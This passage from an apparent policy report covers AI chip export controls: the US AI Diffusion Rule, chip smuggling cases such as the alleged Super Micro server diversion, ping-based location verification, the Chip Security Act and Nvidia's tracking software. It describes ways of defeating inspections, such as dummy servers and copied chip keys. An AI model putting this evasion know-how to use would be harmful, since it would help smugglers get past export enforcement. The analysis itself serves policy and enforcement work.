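On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

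Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to some undamaged sites, including Bushehr. A September agreement in Cairo to restore wider access collapsed within months, after UN sanctions returned and the IAEA Board passed another critical resolution. At the start of 2026 inspectors had still not entered the bombed enrichment plants or checked the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a material whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect within one month. They could no longer establish how much of the stock had survived or where it was.

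## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026: a worldwide ration of chips

The United States controls AI chips mainly at the point of sale, where exporters need a licence for certain chips and certain buyers. No international agency counts AI chips the way the IAEA counts uranium. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and gave most countries a fixed ration of chips through 2027. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

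The rule built on two earlier sets of controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance (TPP). The strictest category now covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's, and some weaker chips with high performance for their size. BIS also extended the controls to other countries of concern, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has therefore needed a licence since then.

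These controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from particular buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that large numbers of chips were a risk almost anywhere, because a big enough cluster can train a frontier model that someone can steal or misuse. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

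### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

BIS exempted eighteen allies from most of the new requirements: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The exemption depended on where the company was headquartered as well as where the chips were located, so an Indian company could not qualify by putting its chips in France.

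The existing near-ban stayed in place for countries under a US arms embargo. There are 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

Every other country got a cap. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* puts their number at about 120. They included India, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

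The table gives the limits for capped countries. The H100 figures come from dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

| Limit | Applies to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | one buyer, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | one country | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National allocation with government assurances | one country | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
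| Validated company, early 2025 | one company in one country | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Validated company, end of 2025 | one company in one country | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Validated company, end of 2026 | one company in one country | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| Validated company, 2027 | one company in one country | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence, but buyers had to certify that they were within the limit and buy directly rather than through a distributor. Exporters had to notify BIS of the larger of these shipments, starting at about 200 H100s. BIS counted only licensed chips against the national allocation, so thirty unrelated buyers placing small orders could have imported as many chips in one year as the allocation allowed in three. The chips would be of limited use for frontier training unless the buyers could link them.

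For larger orders, exporters applied for a licence. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its allocation and then refuse the rest. India, with about 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips could receive up to double the standard allocation.

The rule measured national allocations in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, so the computing power they allowed did not grow as hardware improved. By the National Law Review's figures, an Nvidia B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so an allocation that covered 50,000 H100s would cover only about 14,600 B300s.

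### Validated status: security in exchange for volume

A company could buy chips outside the national allocation by becoming a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS has approved in advance. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a national and a universal version. National status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, and gave each company its own allocation in each country where it was approved.

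In return, the company had to meet the security standards listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. These covered ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, and included FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standards for cloud services. Applicants also had to disclose business ties with government or military bodies in embargoed countries. With validation, a single company could have had 270,000 H100s in a country at the end of 2026, while that country's other buyers shared 50,000.

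BIS set these allocations about twelve months, "or one generation", behind the cluster size that it expected the most advanced models to need. The schedule starts out about right, since the allocation for the end of 2025, 100,000 H100s, equals the capacity of Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024 on Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites. But the 2027 allocation of 320,000 is about a fifth of the capacity that Colossus 2 reached in November 2026. Even if part of that site was used for work other than training, the January 2025 schedule would have kept approved companies much further behind the frontier than BIS intended, unless officials revised it.

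### A worked example

Poland was a capped country. Suppose a Polish company wanted a data centre with 100,000 H100s by the end of 2026. The data centre would need about 150 megawatts if it used as much power per chip as Colossus did in early 2025.

The small-order exception would have let it buy 3,400 chips over two years. With ordinary licences it could have bought about 50,000, if nobody else in Poland had bought any. If the Polish government had obtained the full increase, the national allocation would have been 99,800 chips, still slightly too few, and other Polish buyers would have had none.

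National validated status would have solved the problem by giving the company its own allocation, which would have reached 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 and 270,000 a year later without using up any of Poland's. In return, the company would have had to complete an intensive application, meet the American security standards and continue to depend on approval from Washington.

Poland could also have invited an American cloud company with universal status to build the site. Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the eighteen allies, and it let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group with a single authorisation. BIS limited how they could spread their computing power:

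- at most 25% of a company's total outside the United States and the eighteen allies
- at most 7% in any single capped country
- for American companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in capped countries, including at most 70,000 in Poland. To put 100,000 in Poland, it would have needed about 1.43 million in total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an average of roughly 2.4 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, so the larger ones could probably have built a 100,000-chip site in Poland.

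The percentages improved on the fixed allocations by letting a company's foreign capacity grow in proportion to its total capacity. They also strengthened the few American firms large enough for 7% to be a useful amount.

### The control on model weights

Chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a finished model, so BIS also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. About 32,500 H100s running at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 90 days.

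Exporters would have needed a licence to send such model weights abroad, except for companies from the eighteen allies that met security conditions. BIS would normally have refused licences for most other recipients, reasoning that a single theft can be irreversible. It put no new restriction on using the models over the internet.

The control also applied to weights that foreign companies produced abroad with controlled chips. A capped country that used its whole allocation for one 90-day training run could have reached about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The developer would then have needed American permission to send its own model's weights to most of the world.

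Published weights were exempt. BIS said their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no published model above the threshold. It also exempted any unpublished model that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the Department of Energy judged weaker than the best published one. The effective threshold would have risen as published models improved. This is a sensible way to keep a compute threshold from going out of date, but it requires officials who can compare models reliably. It also lets one company remove the controls on its competitors' weaker models by publishing its own weights.

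BIS's experts agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations, then the next generation, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. The biology trial with novices gives some reason to doubt that forecast, but the cyber results of 2026 fit it better.

### Checking and penalties

The rule relied heavily on paper records. BIS planned to track national allocations from the purchase orders attached to licence applications and to publish running totals. These totals would have shown how many chips BIS had approved for Poland, for example, but not how many were still there. Chips that broke, went missing or left through resale stopped counting towards the limits. An owner who had secretly sold chips could therefore report them as broken and buy replacements, unless someone checked in person. False entries can also hide diversions in the accounts that IAEA inspectors check.

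Violations of the rule carried the penalties already set by export law. Mondaq, a legal news site, puts the maximum civil fine at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal convictions can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also bar an offender from receiving American goods, which a cloud company may fear more than the fine.

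Reviewers from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy needed several kinds of skill. They had to judge a data centre's security and ownership, and once a year they were to reconsider the allocations for later years based on how fast clusters were growing.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS hoped to keep the largest training clusters in places with a low risk of theft and misuse. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the aim as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. With a worldwide licence requirement, the government would also have known where large numbers of chips were going and who used them. A delay of about a year would have given officials time to study each generation of models before the means to build them spread.

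The most original part of the design was using access to chips as a reward. Earlier controls mostly restricted what buyers could get, whereas a data centre operator in Poland or India could now get more chips by improving its security. But the incentive was large only if the cap was tight, and other governments resented the tight cap.

The UAE, India and Singapore objected to a framing in which they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. BIS did describe the allocations for validated companies that way. The European Commission also protested that the rule divided EU members, which share a single market. BIS replied that countries could raise their allocations by offering assurances and that most buyers would never reach the limits. This answered the complaint about quantity better than the complaint about rank, because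 a government that already regarded itself as a close partner of the United States now had to prove its reliability to get what its neighbour received automatically.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued in February 2025 that customers in capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. This risk was probably small in the short run. Chinese buyers were smuggling in American chips on a large scale, which suggests that China's chipmakers had little to spare for export. The argument is stronger for later years, because a country planning its data centres for the 2030s may well want a second supplier, even if that supplier's chips are worse today.

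Under its new leadership, BIS attacked the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and the text partly supports this. An exporter needed a separate application for each capped country, a firm purchase order and a calculation of the total TPP. Licences would usually have lasted one year. Companies with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre. Defenders could point to the exceptions for allies and small orders, which would have spared many buyers this work. The Trump administration promised a "much simpler rule", but its replacement ran to 132 pages when BIS posted it in November 2026. Any attempt to distinguish between customers probably brings some complexity.

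The administration that wrote the rule had little time to build support for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without prior public comment and accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day most of the requirements were due to apply. It received 67 comments (BIS, 2025).

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun preparing to administer the rule. It put up a web page for the national allocations, and officials added a code for small orders to the electronic system in which exporters file their shipments, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced the rule's rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but gave neither a timetable nor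 the intended content, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule legally remained in place. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the decision not to enforce the regulation was also a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, but GAO replied that an instruction covering every company went further than that. GAO also said it knew of no steps the department had taken to repeal the Diffusion Rule properly.

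After the decision, exporters could ship chips without the licence the rule required, but they had to rely on a promise that nobody would prosecute them. The law firm Pillsbury warned that export violations have a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could in theory still prosecute.

The Commerce Department drafted another rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it on 13 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports. The administration also negotiated with individual governments, starting with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025.

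The older controls still applied, but some companies seem to have misunderstood this. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever it was located. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the promise not to enforce had only covered the newer requirements. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had illegally sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. That is plausible, particularly as the guidance let companies keep running chips they had already bought. But the guidance does not prove illegal sales, because an agency may also clarify a rule when lawyers keep asking about it.

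The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and validated status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement controls are narrower and mainly target Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

### Where capacity grew in the meantime

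The largest clusters stayed in the United States without the rule. Every site that Epoch AI ranked as the largest between June 2025 and November 2026 is American. Most of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is also there, which suggests that American companies as a group would have met the rule's 50% limit anyway.

The evidence for capped countries is much less clear. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. It gives no quantities, and the trend began before May 2025, so the lack of enforcement cannot be its only cause. BIS was evidently concerned too, since it imposed new licence requirements on all four countries in November 2026.

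If the United States and China received 82% of the computing power added since 2022, the rest of the world received about 18%, or roughly three million H100-equivalents. That equals about sixty national allocations of 50,000 H100s, spread unevenly over allies and capped countries. A few capped countries may well have exceeded their allocations by the end of 2026. But chips owned by companies with validated status would not have counted toward the caps, and nobody knows how many companies would have obtained that status.

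For the same reason, the episode offers little evidence about the dispute over Chinese suppliers. Buyers never faced the caps, so they never had to choose between improving their security, buying Chinese chips and cheating. The protests of 2025 are better evidence, because governments had to respond to the rule's text whether or not anyone enforced it. Some may have been bargaining for better terms, though.

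The rule also shows how weak a commitment an export regulation can be. BIS created the worldwide ration without a vote in Congress and suspended it four months later with a press release. An operator that had started spending in January 2025 to meet American security standards and qualify for a larger allocation would have lost that promised reward before the first compliance date.

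## Smuggled chips and the Chip Security Act

The Diffusion Rule's purchase orders would have shown who first bought the chips but not where they went afterwards. The older controls on sales to China have the same weakness. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these controls rely on regulators to detect diversion through third countries but don't give them the means to do it.

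By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to include a mechanism for detecting diversion.

### How much has come to light

Nvidia, the main seller, accepts that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed buyers further down a complicated supply chain, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His admission is more credible because it goes against his company's interest, but it does not establish how many chips are smuggled. *Tracking AI Chips*,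 a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the diversion as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports of two smuggling deals. In one, a market vendor was arranging a shipment in Shenzhen worth over $100 million. In the other, more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The office adds that some restricted chips reached Chinese military research institutions.

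A prosecution in New York concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At the Russian deal's price of roughly $37,500 a chip, that would buy about 67,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because a server's price covers more than its chips and a newer chip counts as more than one H100. Still, most of the estimated total clearly lies outside this case, and the estimate depends on how much smuggling one assumes investigators have missed. The total would be about 330,000 chips if the case represents a fifth of the trade, and about 1.3 million if it represents a twentieth.

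The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and concluded that it had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to an Asianet Newsable report based on the committee's press release. This doesn't by itself prove smuggling, because Nvidia legally sold some chips in China before the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, and a Chinese company can also rent restricted chips abroad. The committee was also pressing for the Chip Security Act when it publicised the finding.

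Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted people it accuses of smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, but a court may still reject the charges.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The alleged scheme to divert servers began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

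Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and that others repackaged them and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At the price in the Russian deal, that is about 13,600 chips.

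On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges against Liaw and Chang.

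Super Micro itself is not a defendant. After an independent review, it said in August 2026 that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme.

The case is also a detailed public example of how an inspection can fail. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China by the time the Commerce Department came to inspect them. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and put serial-number labels on them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the inspecting officer.

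An inspector who only compares labels with a list will find nothing wrong in such a warehouse. But if half the servers are dummies, an inspector who switches on ten at random has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the fraud.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, but it stops being useful once someone finds it or separates it from the chips.

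### How a clock can locate a chip

Location verification is a way of checking which country a chip is in after export. CSET judged methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and preferred a ping-based system backed by physical inspections. In a ping-based system, a server measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The chip holds a secret key, and the verifier has a matching public key. The public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
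2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

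maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away, because light travels about 300,000 km a second. Light travels at about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km, but a cautious verifier uses 1,500 km because a radio link can be faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since signing the number takes time, cables rarely run straight and every router adds a delay.

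A chip within 1,500 km of a landmark in Singapore can't be in mainland China or on Hainan island. If the landmark is elsewhere, the chip's response has to arrive sooner. The table gives approximate distances and the corresponding round-trip times at the speed of light.

| Landmark | Distance to the nearest point of mainland China or Hainan | Answer must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 13.1 milliseconds |
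| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.2 milliseconds |

Ordinary network delays could use up much of the Taipei limit even for a chip in the same city. Operators therefore need landmarks close to the data centres they check. They should use several landmarks if possible, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never closer. For that reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), prefers this kind of method to satellite positioning (GPS), which is more precise but easier to fake. Export controls only need to establish roughly where a chip is. The paper found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. It also recommends a central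 registry of where each chip should be, because an official who learns that a chip is in Malaysia cannot otherwise tell whether it belongs there.

A fast, valid answer shows that the chip's key is near the landmark. It doesn't show who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is computing. If somebody copies the key out of the chip, a computer in Singapore can answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA inspectors use seals on the same principle.

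A late or missing answer is even harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China or it may be switched off, under repair or behind a firewall. So the method can confirm that a chip is in a permitted place but not that it is in a forbidden one.

### What Congress would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Members of the House introduced it there a week later, two days after the Trump administration gave up on the Diffusion Rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

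The table compares the U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the March 2026 text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law unless the table gives another starting point.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | every covered chip must have location verification before export | every covered chip must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it |
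| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year |
| What companies must report | credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including cases with evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of further mechanisms | within 1 year | within 2 years |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require suitable mechanisms within 2 years of the study | Commerce may require them within 2 years of the study |

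Under the Senate bill, a company that never checked its chips would have had nothing to report. But the March text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This suits ping-based verification, since a smuggled chip responds late or not at all.

The main duty became looser. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts four kinds of mechanism:

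- periodic audits or stocktaking at the approved site
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- ping-based verification
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The March text also lets Commerce choose between audits and pings. Commerce could therefore comply by relying on periodic inventory audits alone, the kind of check that the dummy servers were meant to deceive. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a site could prepare for every visit. The objection is sound. The Hexapartite negotiators spent years securing short-notice access to centrifuge halls because operators could otherwise prepare for inspections.

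If the president signs the Act in December 2026, the main duty will begin by December 2027 and the study will be due by December 2028. Further mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030. The duty would apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad after it begins, not to those already installed there. That gap would shrink quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the chips in use when the duty begins will make up about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two.

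The Senate bill's list of methods to study included ways to prevent tampering, verify what a chip is computing and change how a stolen chip works. The numbering in the July 2025 redraft suggests that its drafters deleted all three items. They kept a general instruction to consider other methods.

All these versions let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, but none requires it to. Uranium accounting, by contrast, is compulsory. Without a full record, Commerce would have to rely on each exporter to know where its chips should be, even after a resale. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when a chip is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

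The bill also contains the beginnings of an access agreement. Its sponsors expected that better detection of smuggling would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Commerce would have to recommend each year whether to relax controls for destinations where chips carry the approved mechanisms, but it would not have to act on its recommendation. The Senate bill adds no new penalty, so violations would presumably fall under existing export law.

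Congress attached the measure to the annual defence bill, together with two other bills on chip sales and chipmaking tools. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had become the last lawmaker to approve including all three the day before. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose the method.

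### Nvidia's own software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for confirmation.

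Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 the company said that neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software if they were outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The announcement came the day before Huang's first congressional hearing on smuggling, so Nvidia had an obvious reason to show progress.

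The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads operating data without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The system also uses communication delays to estimate whether a chip is at its authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it can also verify cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

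The software also works on the older Hopper generation, but without that check. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, two of the chips named in the Super Micro indictment. For these chips, Nvidia has to rely more on data from the server, which a smuggler may control.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or more than 10 million. Even if each covered chip had three times the computing power of an H100, the software would cover only about 3% of Nvidia's total. The number of chips covered is not evidence that the software catches diversion. A good test would be to have a skilled team move some chips and try to hide the move.

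Nvidia has not given a timetable for the new requirement or a precise method for checking locations during government audits. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it profits from every chip it sells and would run the system that reveals which customers to cut off. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers instead. Other companies may want the work. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls*, for example, advertises such a service.

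### Objections and replies

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque, multilayered infrastructure. This argument is stronger against continuous tracking than against occasional pings, which need only a periodic response from each chip and not a map of the whole data centre. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could have in place in about a year, which makes the House committee's one-year deadline look realistic.

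The article's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Telling the two apart requires customer checks.

Security engineers worry that any added feature may give attackers a new way in, and foreign buyers may fear that Washington could switch off their chips. The July 2025 redraft addresses these concerns by specifying that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also rules out a requirement to build location verification into the hardware. But the redraft does not ban kill switches, and a buyer who wants a guarantee would need a ban. The buyers' fear has some technical basis, since Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes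 Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can already restrict where a chip works.

The threat to privacy depends on the design. A ping alone reveals that a chip is switched on and roughly how far away it is. Operating data can reveal how heavily a company uses its chips, which competitors would like to know. The Hexapartite compromise addressed a similar concern by limiting what inspectors could see. The Senate bill would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it adds further mechanisms, but sets no specific limits on the data.

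*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. China's government has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and the two bills attached with it as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Beijing's hostility is weak evidence of how other customers will react, because the Act aims to keep chips out of China. The views of buyers in Malaysia or India matter more to the question of trust. They might accept such controls in return for larger shipments, but the bill does not promise them any.

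Estimates of the cost depend on what they include. IAPS called the software relatively cheap, while CSET describes the cost of deploying location verification as "feasible but non-trivial." CSET expects verification to make smuggling more expensive and to produce leads, which it recommends following up with physical inspections. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the technology's shortcomings.

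Following up the leads may be the harder part. If a system checked a million exported chips every month and 1% failed to respond for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 10,000 false alarms a month. Officials could reduce the number by grouping alarms by site, since 2,000 chips that disappear from one data centre on the same day deserve more attention than 2,000 scattered faults. They would still need staff who can tell a network fault from a lie and reach a warehouse in another country before anyone rearranges it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

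### Paying informants

Employees often know things that a ping cannot reveal, such as who really uses a cluster or why a warehouse is full of dummy servers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senator Rounds sponsored with the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay them for information. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it then went to the House.

A whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass workers for lawful reports. Federal employees acting within their duties, people linked to terrorism, and anyone on a sanctions list could not claim an award.

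Export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 could in theory bring a fine of $1.02 billion and a whistleblower award of $102–306 million. But the government can collect that much only from a company with assets it can reach. Someone who reported a front company with an empty bank account would receive almost nothing, so the incentive to report is greatest for employees of established manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies.

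The same fines would pay for the programme through a new compliance fund. Mangalorean's account of the bill mentions no new investigators, although the 60-day deadline would add to BIS's work.

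## Rented computing power and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can rent AI chips abroad instead of smuggling them. It can connect to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, upload its data and training program, pay for the chip time and download the finished model weights. The chips stay where they are supposed to be, so a location check would not detect this.

US export controls did not clearly cover rented computing power, because they apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or hands over. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government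 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

The controls of October 2023 covered chips shipped anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. They left unclear whether a chip installed in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese company was "for" that company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where operators built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Some chips were probably also smuggled from those countries into China, but buyers had less reason to take that risk while renting appeared to be legal.

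### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is the best-known company in this dispute. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025 and looked into whether Megaspeed had made false declarations when buying servers. In June 2025, Singapore worked with the United States on an inspection at Megaspeed to check on chips after delivery.

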